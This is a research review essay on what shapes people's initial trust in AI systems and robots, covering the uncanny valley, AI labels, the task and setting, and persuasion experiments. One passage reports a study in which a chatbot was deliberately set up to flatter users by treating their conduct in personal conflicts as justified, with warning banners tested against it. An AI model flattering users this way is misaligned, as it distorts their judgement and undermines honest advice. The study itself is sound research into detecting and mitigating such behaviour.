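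The follow-up also tested a popular explanation, that near-human faces disturb people because they are hard to classify. Participants sorted each face as "robot" or "human" while the researchers tracked their mouse movements for signs of hesitation. Participants were most divided about faces at around 42.5 on the human-likeness scale, but on average they did not dislike those faces. Mathur and colleagues think a more promising explanation is that people react to mismatched features, such as mechanical eyes in an otherwise human face. Gong and Nass's findings about mismatched voices would fit that idea.

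People may avoid very humanlike robots as well as rate them badly. In an experiment reported in *Conceptualization and Validation of a Novel Protocol for Investigating the Uncanny Valley* (Strait, 2018), 60 students looked at 60 pictures of robots and people and could press a key to remove any picture. On average, they removed 47 per cent of the most humanlike robots because the pictures unnerved them, compared with 26 per cent of the least humanlike robots and 4 per cent of the people. The published statistics imply that this comparison covers only 42 of the 60 students. If the other 18 were left out because they never removed a picture, the percentages overstate how much a typical student avoided the robots.

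In a further experiment, 71 students first did a simple task with a robot or a person in the room. They still removed 66 per cent of the most humanlike robots, and Strait concludes that exposure does not reduce the aversion. But the robots they met were only slightly or moderately humanlike. Meeting a robot with a plastic head may not prepare people for one with a silicone face and eyelashes, so the experiment does not show whether people get used to the robots they find eerie.

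### Whether the valley extends to trust

People can dislike a machine's face and still trust the machine. Ruth may find the tablet creepy and still order the 160 crates. Mathur and Reichling therefore also had people play the investment game with the 80 robots. In their version, described in Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"*, participants had a fixed sum of imaginary money for each face, and the experimenter would triple whatever they sent to the robot. Participants believed that the real robots were playing from their laboratories and that good results would earn a real bonus.

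As the robots became more humanlike, people sent them less money at first and then more, with the most going to the most humanlike robots. This dip resembles the valley for liking, but it is shallower and less robust. According to Discover, it disappeared when the researchers looked only at unemotional faces. It also did not appear when they repeated the game with digitally edited faces that ranged from machine to human, although liking clearly dipped for those faces too.

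The dip in trust may have disappeared among unemotional faces partly because only 50 of the 80 faces showed little emotion, and a smaller set gives a less precise curve. But liking still dipped among the same 50, and trust should have dipped too if it simply followed liking. Perhaps the robots in the middle of the range happened to have less friendly expressions, and participants sent them less money for that reason, as they would with an unfriendly-looking person. Mathur told Discover that the valley can still substantially influence trust, but that trust is "more context-dependent" than liking.

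Wu and colleagues (2016) report that Mathur and Reichling concluded from an earlier investment game that people would wager more with mechanical robots than with humanoid ones, which agrees with the first part of the curve. Koschate, Potter and colleagues found in *Overcoming the Uncanny Valley* that a highly humanlike robot seemed less uncanny when it displayed emotions. A robot's expression can therefore change people's responses even if its human-likeness stays the same, and studies that don't control for expression may confuse the two effects.

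### How much a humanlike design adds on average

*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, pooled 49 studies in which 3,556 participants rated real robots, or pictures or videos of them, on the same two questionnaires. Robots that seemed more human were rated as more likable, but this effect levelled off about three quarters of the way up the scale. Human-likeness explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in liking between samples. The meta-analysis did not find the drop in liking that the uncanny valley hypothesis predicts for robots that look almost human. However, hardly any of the robots scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness, and a third of the ratings were of NAO, which is easily recognised as a robot. Mara and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor reject the hypothesis.

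This is a good reason for caution if the valley lies close to the human end, as Mori thought. But the robots in the meta-analysis should have covered the valley if it lies where Mathur and colleagues found it, because the robots' median score was about 40 per cent of the way up the scale. The two scales may not be comparable, though. Participants in the follow-up rated robots alongside photographs of real people, which probably made the robots look more mechanical. They also saw only still faces, while most participants in the meta-analysis saw a whole robot that moved. A face that looks eerie in a close-up may bother people less when it is part of a whole, moving robot.

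Neither of these projects measured trust, but Xu and colleagues pooled 44 effects on trust, with 4,147 participants in total. Each effect compares a more humanlike or natural version of a robot or virtual agent with a less humanlike one. They report correlations, which can be converted to Cohen's d. Some of their estimates are ranges because some studies reported only that a result was not significant. The lower figure counts those results as zero, and the higher one leaves them out.

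| Cue | Number of effects | Correlation with trust | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 8 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.41 to 0.65 |
| Gaze and facial expression | 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.35 to 0.58 |
| Language | 7 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Voice | 8 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Appearance, such as body shape | 13 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| All cues | 44 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.28 to 0.35 |

Humanlike design raises trust slightly on average. The −0.83 for robots in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it comes mostly from comparisons of people's responses to a robot and to a human.

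Appearance in the ordinary sense has the smallest effect in the table, and its confidence interval includes zero, which fits poorly with the view that appearance matters most. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the humanlike robots may have fallen into the uncanny valley, or that machinelike ones may have benefited from the machine heuristic. If Ruth's tablet looks like a calculator, she may trust it for that reason. Under either explanation, looks could matter a good deal in a particular case and still have little effect on average.

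The cues with larger effects are mostly things a robot does, such as following people with its eyes or gesturing smoothly. Unlike a smile, which people can see in a photograph, these cues are visible only once the robot is running, so they can affect trust within seconds of a meeting but not beforehand. The figure for language is also doubtful as evidence about surface cues because it partly reflects how people responded to a robot's performance. One of the comparisons behind it is between a robot that made errors and one that did not.

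### Whether an AI teammate looks as if it belongs

Managers may judge a face on a tablet as a possible colleague, not just as a stranger. Agata Mirowska and a co-author describe experiments on this in *Embedding AI in the workplace* (2026), an article from her business school, NEOMA. Participants saw a kind of identity card for an AI agent that might join their team, with a picture and a short description of its temperament. The agents varied in how human they looked, their gender, and whether they were warm or focused on performance. Participants then said whether the agent seemed strange, whether they trusted it and if they would work with it.

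People found agents with more realistic pictures less strange and were more willing to work with them. Cartoonlike agents seemed less credible in a professional setting. These results can fit with the uncanny valley, because a realistic picture of an avatar can look nearly the same as a photograph of a person, and Mathur and colleagues found that people like faces most at that end of the scale. A convincing human face is much easier to draw than to build, so a supplier who puts a face on a screen can avoid the valley in a way that a robotics company can't.

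People were less willing to accept an agent whose gender and temperament didn't match the stereotype of the job, so realism alone was not enough. The same picture and description helped in one workplace and did harm in another. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole effect to the face, especially since Mirowska and her co-author also described the agent's temperament to participants in words. The experiment with the supposedly caring chatbot showed that a description such as "warm" can influence trust without any picture.

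### Pictures and physical robots

Almost all of these experiments used pictures. Critics object that pictures may exaggerate what people say and understate what they do. Someone shown only a close-up of a silicone face and asked whether it is creepy will probably say yes, but the same person in a hotel lobby might just ask the robot for the room key. On the other hand, people may react more strongly to a robot in the room, because it can step too close or hold out a hand.

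Some evidence weighs against a large difference in how people respond to physical and virtual robots. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) drew on 34 studies that compared a robot in the room with the same or a similar robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how human the robot seemed, how strongly people felt they were with another social being, or how engaged they were. However, results varied between studies, and the analysis could have missed a real difference because each outcome was based on only 10 to 12 studies with about 40 to 60 participants each. The analysis also did not include trust.

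Esterwood and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis that supports half of the objection. In that analysis, a physical body improved objectively measured outcomes but not self-reported ones. If this holds for trust, people who say they trust a pictured robot and a real one equally may still behave differently towards the real one.

The meta-analysis of trust by Xu and colleagues similarly found that humanlike cues raised trust more in studies where the robot was physically present. This finding concerns how much difference a cue makes, so it can hold even if the average response to a real robot and a pictured one is the same. But it comes from comparing separate studies, which differed in other ways too. Xu and colleagues also left out studies that measured trust only through behaviour, so their results can't establish whether a friendly face leads people to hand over more money.

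Behaviour towards a physical robot is also harder to interpret as a response to its looks. *Playing the 'Trust Game' with Robots* (Ramos Mota, Rea and colleagues, 2016) analysed people's investments and interviews, and suggested that they trust robots in much the same way as they trust people. When the usual social signals were missing, they drew on past experience with people or tried things out to see how the robot would respond. This suggests that an early impression from a robot's face may soon compete with what people learn by testing it.

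### Text assistants

Most people who use AI at work see only a text box, a name and perhaps a small icon. By Lombard and Xu's ranking, text alone isn't enough to make people respond socially, so this kind of cue should make little difference to a text assistant. The experiments that Xu and colleagues list are mostly consistent with this. People trusted a phone's voice assistant hardly more when it had a human voice than when it used text alone (d of about 0.05, 111 participants), and they trusted a robot that spoke only slightly more than one that communicated in text (d of about 0.27, 198 participants).

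Adding a picture can weaken people's feeling that they are dealing with another social being. In a 1999 experiment by Lee and Nass with 48 participants, this feeling was stronger when people saw only a text box than when a stick figure represented the agent. Xu and colleagues think anonymity may have helped, because people who see no body can imagine a suitable one, while a stick figure prevents this. The experiment measured this feeling but did not measure trust.

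These studies predate current language models, whose fluent replies may seem more human than the text in older experiments. In the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, a description of the chatbot's motives changed how people judged GPT-3 but not how they judged ELIZA, although both communicated only in text. People therefore don't seem to need a face to respond socially to such a system. But they can't see its fluency until it first replies. If the supplier replaced the face on Owen's tablet with a text box, he would have only the name, the icon and the note to go on until then, and of these only the icon is part of the system's appearance.

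## The view that the task and setting matter most

Owen knows what the program is for and which company put it in his stockroom. Some researchers think this knowledge shapes his trust more than the program's label or appearance does. In their view, people first consider what job the machine will do, so the same label can raise trust in one setting and lower it in another. If so, experiments on the AI label have produced conflicting results partly because they tested AI in different jobs.

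Researchers often group the task, the stakes and the institution that vouches for the system under the word "context". Suppose a hospital adopts the grocery chain's program to forecast how many units of blood it will need next week. The task hardly changes, because the program still predicts a quantity from past figures. But the stakes rise, because a patient could die if the blood runs out, and a hospital now vouches for the program instead of a grocer. If people trusted the program more in the hospital than in the shop, researchers could not tell whether the stakes or the institution made the difference.

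### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose that people prefer AI to a human only when AI seems more capable at the task and the task doesn't seem to call for personal treatment, meaning attention to what is particular about an individual. Under their proposal, people prefer a human if either condition is not met.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, an article about this research, gives sales forecasting as one example. A program can compare years of sales from hundreds of shops, which no buyer could do in a morning, so Ruth probably thinks it more capable. The forecast is about milk, not Ruth, so personal treatment seems unnecessary. The rule therefore predicts that she will prefer the program.

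Now suppose Ruth has a worrying mole and knows that a program detects skin cancer more accurately than her doctor does. The program seems more capable, but she may feel that her doctor would consider her family history and years of working outdoors. The rule predicts that she will prefer the doctor, and it would predict the same if she doubted the program's accuracy. On this account, proof of accuracy is therefore not enough to change her mind.

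An experiment by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge fits this prediction. According to the review *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, consumers were less likely to use healthcare when an AI provided it, would pay less for it, and were less sensitive to differences in how well providers performed. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient.

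Two people can apply the same rule to the same task and disagree. In an example from MIT Sloan, a recruiter considers sorting CVs impersonal, while the applicants consider it very personal. Ruth might even object to the milk forecast if she thinks her shop, with its village fair and its one large café, is unlike any other.

To test the rule, Qin and colleagues combined 442 effects from 163 studies (82,078 participants) that compared responses to AI with responses to humans. The effects cover 93 decisions, from cancer diagnosis to film recommendations. Coders rated each decision for how capable AI seemed and how necessary personal treatment seemed. People preferred AI where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In the other cases combined, they preferred humans (d = −0.50, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.63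 to −0.37).

In a further analysis, Qin and colleagues left out eight extreme results and reported each combination separately:

| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems necessary | Number of effects | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
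| No | No | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The average is positive only where the rule predicts it. Among tasks at which AI seems more capable, the average is 0.70 lower when the task needs personal treatment, so capability alone doesn't win people over. The pattern was the same when the researchers split "yes" from "no" at the median rating, and when they left out the weaker studies. But the second row, which covers cases like Ruth's mole, is based on only 27 effects from 14 samples.

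The last two rows are harder to explain because people resisted an incapable AI slightly less when the task was personal. If they want machines to leave personal matters alone, they should have resisted it most in that case. The result is still consistent with the rule, which predicts only whether people prefer the AI or a human, not how strongly. But it suggests that the wish for personal treatment matters mainly when people have no other reason to reject the machine.

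The prediction intervals imply that, if true effects follow a bell curve, about one in five studies of capable AI on impersonal tasks would find that people prefer the human, contrary to the rule. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, acknowledges in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that other things matter too.

### Whether the rule predicts or only describes

The coders judged how capable AI seemed, but most participants were never asked. Participants may have seen AI quite differently, especially in the older studies, as the articles in the meta-analysis go back to 2000. The latest are from 2022, too early to show how people respond after years of using chatbots.

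Qin and colleagues also devised the rule to reconcile existing findings. Their data include the experiments on algorithms by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues. Explaining known results is easier than predicting new ones, particularly with a term as flexible as "personal". Whenever people reject a capable AI in an experiment, one could say afterwards that the task must have seemed personal to them. Rating every task on the same scale makes such explanations harder to invent but doesn't rule them out.

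One result doesn't fit well with the rule that people trust algorithms less on personal matters. Logg and colleagues found that people gave an algorithm more weight than other participants when estimating how much one person would like another as a date, which most people would presumably consider a personal matter. However, the human advice came from strangers rather than from a friend who knew the couple, and the rule does not distinguish between the two.

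Qin and colleagues compared their rule with alternatives based on the popular idea that people trust machines with logic but not with feelings. They had 13 coders rate how analytical and how emotional each decision was, then tried three other pairs of ratings: analytical with personal, capable with emotional, and analytical with emotional. None of the pairs picked out tasks for which people significantly preferred AI. Where AI seemed capable, the average was 0.18 for emotional tasks and 0.07 for unemotional ones, and neither differed clearly from zero. This makes it less likely that any plausible pair of ratings would have worked as well.

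A new test would begin with tasks that nobody has studied. Researchers would ask one group of people how capable AI seems at each task and whether the task calls for personal treatment, then use the answers to write down what the rule predicts. They would then show a second group identical advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human. They could also change how personal a single task seems. Half the managers might read that milk sells in the same pattern everywhere, and half that every shop has its own pattern. If the rule is right, the managers who read that every shop has its own pattern should be more inclined to prefer the buyer's forecast to the program's, even though the program and the milk are the same for both halves.

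The meta-analysis also found that appreciation of AI was stronger for attitudes than for behaviour, and stronger when different people judged the AI and the human. Appreciation was stronger in countries with low unemployment, and aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. Lu suggests that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to embrace it. That may be true, but countries with high and low unemployment differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't show which individuals were worried.

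MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that appreciation was also stronger for robots with a physical body, such as those that serve in restaurants. This conflicts with the poor average for robots in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, which is another reason not to give much weight to either result.

### Separating the task from the stakes

Averages for whole fields, such as law or transport, mix the task with the stakes and the institution. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, go some way towards separating them. They combined 287 effects from 136 studies, with 119,358 participants in total, and found a slight preference for humans overall (d = −0.15). They then estimated how much each feature of the AI and its task changed that preference when the other features stayed the same:

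| Feature | Effects with this feature | Change in d |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 21 | 0.48 |
| AI carries out decisions instead of advising | 153 | −0.34 |
| Task involves sensitive personal data | 44 | −0.23 |
| Task involves moral judgement | 76 | −0.20 |
| Outcome affects people other than the user | 33 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Professional instead of consumer setting | 117 | 0.03 (not significant) |

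The figure for capability agrees with the first part of Qin and colleagues' proposed rule. Li and colleagues did not code whether a task needs personal treatment, though tasks involving someone's medical records often would. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The stakes seem to matter less than the kind of task, at least if stakes are measured by whether the outcome affects other people. This measure is crude, because a bad film recommendation can affect a whole family, while a wrong dose of insulin may affect only the patient. Classifying tasks by whether they involve moral judgement also partly captures stakes, because court and hiring decisions involve moral judgement and can ruin someone's life.

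Li and colleagues interpret their results by asking whether people treat AI as a tool or as an agent. They worked out what each view would predict, but did not classify the systems in the studies as tools or agents. If people see AI as a tool, they should prefer systems that do many jobs and cost nothing. If they see it as an agent, they should prefer specialists, as with doctors and lawyers, and may take a fee as a sign of quality. People responded better to general-purpose AI than to specialised AI, by 0.28, which fits the tool view. They also responded better to AI that cost money, by 0.37, which fits the agent view, but only eight effects concerned paid AI, and the result changed with the method of analysis. The two views also made opposite predictions about how users' involvement in the AI's work would affect their responses, but involvement made no clear difference. The evidence therefore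 does not show that people see AI mainly as a tool or mainly as an agent.

An experiment by Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, gives a more direct comparison of fields because the same people judged all of them. The 146 participants were students, cadets at the US Military Academy, and adults with an average age of about 70. Each read 16 short stories about someone using an automated device, such as a pacemaker, a weather radio or a bank's automatic bill payment. They then rated from 1 to 7 whether the person should trust it. These were the average ratings:

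| Field | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Transport | 5.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Banking | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Health | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

(The paper also gives 5.5 for older adults' trust in electronics, but 5.8 fits their overall average better.)

Stakes alone cannot explain why trust differed between fields in the study by Pak and colleagues. They classed transport and health as high-stakes, because a failure could injure or kill someone, and electronics and banking as low-stakes. Students trusted transport about as much as electronics, and older adults trusted transport more than electronics. Both groups trusted banking hardly more than health.

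Familiarity doesn't explain these differences in trust well either. In an earlier survey, both young and older adults knew banking technology better than transport technology, yet the students and older adults in this experiment trusted transport technology more. Pak and colleagues think people may overrate driver aids such as blind-spot alerts because they don't know the aids' limits.

Each story said whether the device had worked, so these ratings do not measure initial trust alone. Each story also featured a different device, so the low score for health may reflect doubts about particular devices rather than about health technology in general.

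Trust differed as much between groups as between fields. Cadets showed no significant difference in trust between fields. Cadets and older adults also trusted devices that had failed about as much as devices that had worked, while students rated their trust in the failed devices 2.1 points lower. Pak and colleagues suggest that military training teaches cadets to trust their teammates, including automated ones. Findings from students about which tasks people trust machines with may not apply to other groups.

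### Advice and action

Ruth has to trust a program more if it orders 160 crates itself than if it suggests the number and leaves the decision to her, even though the forecast is the same. In the meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, giving AI this kind of authority lowered people's acceptance of it relative to a human by 0.34, one of the larger changes they found. Zehnle and colleagues also found more resistance to AI that acts largely by itself.

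In the experiment by Pak and colleagues, only the cadets showed this pattern overall. Their trust ratings averaged 5.8 for devices that provided information and 3.5 for devices that made decisions or acted. For health devices, the gap was wider, at 6.2 against 2.7. Students and older adults trusted the two kinds of device about equally. Age alone can't explain why only the cadets showed the gap, since the students were about as old, but the different devices in the stories could be part of the reason.

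In *First impressions of a financial AI assistant* (2023), 127 people, recruited through an Austrian university campus, watched a video of less than two minutes in which a fictional AI introduced itself. In one version, it offered to help with savings and deposits if the user connected it to an account. In the other, it said it would connect itself and take care of everything without any effort from the user. The two versions differed in only six phrases. Participants clearly noticed which assistant was more independent, but they trusted both about equally and were equally willing to use them. They also didn't find the more independent one more uncanny.

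This is good evidence about initial trust, because nobody had used the assistant and the task stayed the same. The result is also surprising, since people might hesitate to give a machine access to a bank account. However, the researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. Participants also knew that no one would touch their real savings.

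The result could be consistent with the meta-analysis. Li and colleagues measured the gap between responses to AI and to a human, while this experiment compared two versions of an AI. The gap could grow because people like a human adviser more when she takes full charge, even if their trust in the AI stays the same.

Participants also wrote 358 short descriptions of the assistant. The researchers compared the 36 people whose trust was above the midpoint of the scale with the 62 whose trust was below it. In the high-trust group, 46 per cent described the assistant with a word meaning useful, compared with 15 per cent in the low-trust group. For words suggesting danger, such as "suspect", the figures were 6 per cent and 30 per cent. The high-trust group also had a stronger general tendency to trust. People's trust can therefore differ widely even when the task, the stakes and the assistant's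 authority are the same.

### Expertise and fit with the surroundings

People might trust a machine less if it looks out of place, as someone in a white coat does beside a production line. Krop, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Expertise, Humanness, and Congruence on Perceived Trust, Warmth, Competence*, asked participants to imagine their first day as head of research at a toy factory. They had to repair a robot arm, rearrange a production line and make decisions about staff. They had seven and a half minutes with the manuals and notes, too little to understand everything, and then watched videos of a digital mentor giving advice.

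The mentor was introduced as an expert or a novice, and as a human colleague or an AI. It stood in front of a production line and looked like a factory worker, an office worker or a physician. Participants rated it after watching all three videos, so the ratings reflect its advice as well as their first impression.

Describing the mentor as an expert raised trust substantially (Cohen's d of roughly 1.1). Calling it human or AI made no significant difference, and neither did dressing it for the factory or the office. By this measure, the mentor's described expertise mattered far more than whether it suited its surroundings.

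But the experiment hardly tested whether a bad fit reduces trust. Only 43 per cent of those who saw the mentor dressed as a physician recognised it as one, and most of the others took it for a factory worker or a food chemist. The researchers therefore excluded everyone in that group, which left 68 of the 103 participants and removed the most obvious mismatch. The office worker did not seem significantly less plausible in the factory than the factory worker did, so the remaining participants may have had no reason to distrust the mentor because of its clothes.

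Krop and colleagues nonetheless conclude that a good fit can make people more willing to use an AI. They base this on a further analysis that accounts for how competent and plausible the mentor seemed, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). They also cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, which found that people trusted avatars less when the avatars didn't match their virtual surroundings. The idea remains plausible, but the factory experiment adds little support for it.

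Expertise can also outweigh the task. Krop and colleagues describe an experiment by Hou and Jung in which describing an adviser as an expert cancelled out any effect of whether it was human or AI. Whether the task was analytical or creative made no difference. In research by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, however, people preferred algorithms for predicting the weather or stock prices and humans for diagnosing patients or driving. But when these participants chose directly, the alternative to the algorithm was a "qualified person", so some may have chosen the person for being qualified rather than for being human.

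### Who vouches for the system

The institution is the hardest part of context to isolate because it usually changes along with the task. When students trust a bank's automatic payments less than a weather radio, they may doubt the software or dislike banks. The comparison between professional and consumer settings by Li and colleagues doesn't isolate the institution's effect, since a professional setting can be a respected hospital or an unpopular employer. The toy factory comparison can't show that effect either, because the mentor's clothes changed while the company stayed the same.

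There are hints that people care who is behind a system. In the study of the financial assistant, people with high trust thought much better of the developers' intentions than people with low trust did, a difference as large as the one for the assistant's competence. But the study did not vary who the developers were, and participants who liked the assistant may simply have assumed that its developers meant well. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, people trusted universities' AI more than companies' AI, but they may have been picturing different uses, such as finding tumours for a university's AI and choosing advertisements for a company's.

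An experimenter could isolate the effect of the institution by changing only its name in the note to the managers. Some managers might read "The supplier recommends this program", while others read the same sentence with "Head office" or "The university" as the subject.

Suppose Ruth is more willing to use the program when head office recommends it. She may think head office has probably checked the forecasts, because it loses money when milk goes off. That would be a sensible reason to trust the program more. But she may also think nobody can blame her for following head office's advice, and then she would rely on the program more without trusting it more. Researchers could tell the difference by letting her bet a little of her own money on the forecast, with nobody at head office watching.

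## Whether first impressions affect behaviour and survive experience

Supporters of all five views assume that initial trust has consequences. But Ruth might distrust the program on Monday morning and still order the 160 crates, or she might forget her distrust by the third delivery. In either case, it would hardly matter whether the name, the face or head office's recommendation had caused her distrust. Much of the evidence so far consists of ratings that people gave with nothing to lose. It doesn't show whether first impressions change what people do, or whether they last once people have seen the system work.

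### Labels on persuasive messages

Persuasion experiments can test a label's effect on large samples. Researchers measure people's opinions, show them a message with or without an AI label, and measure their opinions again. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read an AI-written message about one policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages. They told one group that an expert AI model had generated the message, told another that a human policy expert had written it, and told a third nothing about its author.

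The messages changed support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They changed support by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

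Most participants believed their label (94.6 per cent of those with the AI label and 89.3 per cent of those with the human label), so they hadn't simply overlooked it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded those who doubted their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. A modest penalty for the AI label is therefore still possible. The lower end of the main confidence interval, −2.89, would be about 30 per cent of the messages' average effect.

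Readers in Altay and Gilardi's experiment did rate headlines lower when they carried an AI label. A headline makes a claim without giving reasons, while the policy messages gave readers an argument to consider. The word "expert" may also have kept readers from marking down the AI's messages. The policy study chose issues on which few people had firm views, so participants had little reason to look for an excuse to dismiss the message.

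The label did matter when the beliefs were more personal. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Each described a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Two groups then debated it for three rounds with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. One group knew it was an AI, while the other believed it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. A control group talked to the chatbot about the fire service.

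Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points out of 100 with the AI label and by about 13 with the human label, while it rose by just under 1 point in the control group. Ballot and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would reduce confidence more, because they thought people would find a machine more neutral than a person and feel less embarrassed at being corrected by it. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and felt that the AI put more pressure on their freedom to decide. The machine heuristic therefore seems to have failed where it should have been useful.

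However, the researchers excluded 87 people, roughly a third of those whose partner was labelled human, because they doubted the label. These people may have been more sceptical than the other participants, and the researchers didn't screen people with the AI label in a similar way. If the 87 changed their minds only as much as people with the AI label did, including them would cut the gap between the labels from about 6 points to 4. If they didn't change their minds at all, the gap would fall below 2.

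Boissin and colleagues had earlier used almost the same method with conspiracy theories of all kinds and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, and that opinions of chatbots had worsened by the time of their experiment. The studies differed in both topic and date, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

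### Warnings about flattery

A supplier could also warn users about a specific fault. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat identifying the chatbot as an AI. A second version added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The remaining participants saw no banner.

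These are the differences from the group without a banner, as Cohen's d:

| Outcome | AI disclosure | Warning of flattery | Warning of flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | within 0.08 of zero | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | within 0.08 of zero | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | within 0.08 of zero | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
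| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain disclosure had no detectable effect on any outcome, perhaps because most people who get an instant, patient reply in a chat window already assume it comes from a machine. Both warnings lowered trust, but neither significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

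One explanation is that flattery influences people through their feelings, even when they know to expect it. Participants who read the warnings felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't.

The gap between trust and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests, though. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09, although only the first effect was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The confidence intervals for the two warnings' effects on that belief reach −0.19 and −0.20, so they don't rule out an effect of that size. The experiment also had no chatbot that disagreed with people, so it relies on earlier studies to show that flattery had an influence for the warnings to reduce.

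### Why persuasion is not reliance

Initial trust may matter more for relying on a system than these results suggest, because the results concern people changing their minds after reading an argument. A reader can find an argument's reasons convincing without trusting whoever wrote them. The forecast of 160 crates comes without reasons, so Ruth can't tell whether the program has accounted for a school holiday or added a column twice. She has to judge the forecast by what she thinks of its source.

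One would therefore expect a label to matter more for a bare number than for an argument. The experiments by Logg and colleagues fit this, since the same estimate of a stranger's weight had 50% more influence on participants when they thought it came from an algorithm. The debates about COVID-19 may fit too, because most people can't check claims about vaccine trials and have to take somebody's word for them. But readers of the policy messages couldn't check every claim either, so being unable to check claims can't be the whole explanation.

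The consequences of being wrong also differ. A survey participant who becomes more favourable to paying student athletes loses nothing if the message was wrong, but if Ruth orders 160 crates and sells 100, she has to pour away 60. She might find a persuasive case for the larger order interesting and still not act on it. People can also rely on advice without being persuaded by it, as when Ruth sends the order because the lorry is about to leave.

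Some experiments have measured behaviour more directly, such as the one in which customers bought far less from a sales bot that disclosed it was a bot. Customers could end the call as soon as they knew, before hearing much of the offer. First impressions seem most likely to change behaviour when, as here, people have little other information or can easily leave.

### Trust after dealing with a machine

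If first impressions last, people should still trust machines and humans differently after dealing with both. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that compared people's responses to machines, including chatbots, virtual humans and robots, with their responses to human partners who performed equally well. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. Negative figures mean a less favourable response to the machine.

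| Response | Studies | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Stated trust | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Liking | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Judgement of competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Helping or sharing | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

Neither kind of trust differed significantly between partners. This could mean that there was no difference or that the studies were too small to find one, so Zhou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which here show how much more probable the data are if there is no difference than if there is one. For trust shown in behaviour, the data were about 13 times as probable if there was no difference, which is strong support for no difference. For stated trust, they were only about 3 times as probable, so a small average preference for humans remains possible.

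These results give some support to the idea that people judge machines on their merits once they have met them, but only the studies in the first two rows measured trust. Their results varied a good deal, so an average near zero could still include situations where people trusted the machine much less and others where they trusted it more. The studies also compared responses to two kinds of partner rather than one person's trust before and after the interaction, so participants who trusted both partners equally at the end may have done so from the start.

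The competence ratings are harder to reconcile with the idea that experience corrects first impressions. People rated the machines almost half a standard deviation less competent than the human partners, even though both performed equally well, so something other than performance must have lowered the ratings. The gap was −0.67 for physical machines and −0.23 for virtual ones, and it was small and not significant where the machine and the human looked alike. Experiencing equal performance apparently didn't remove the gap, at least in the time people had.

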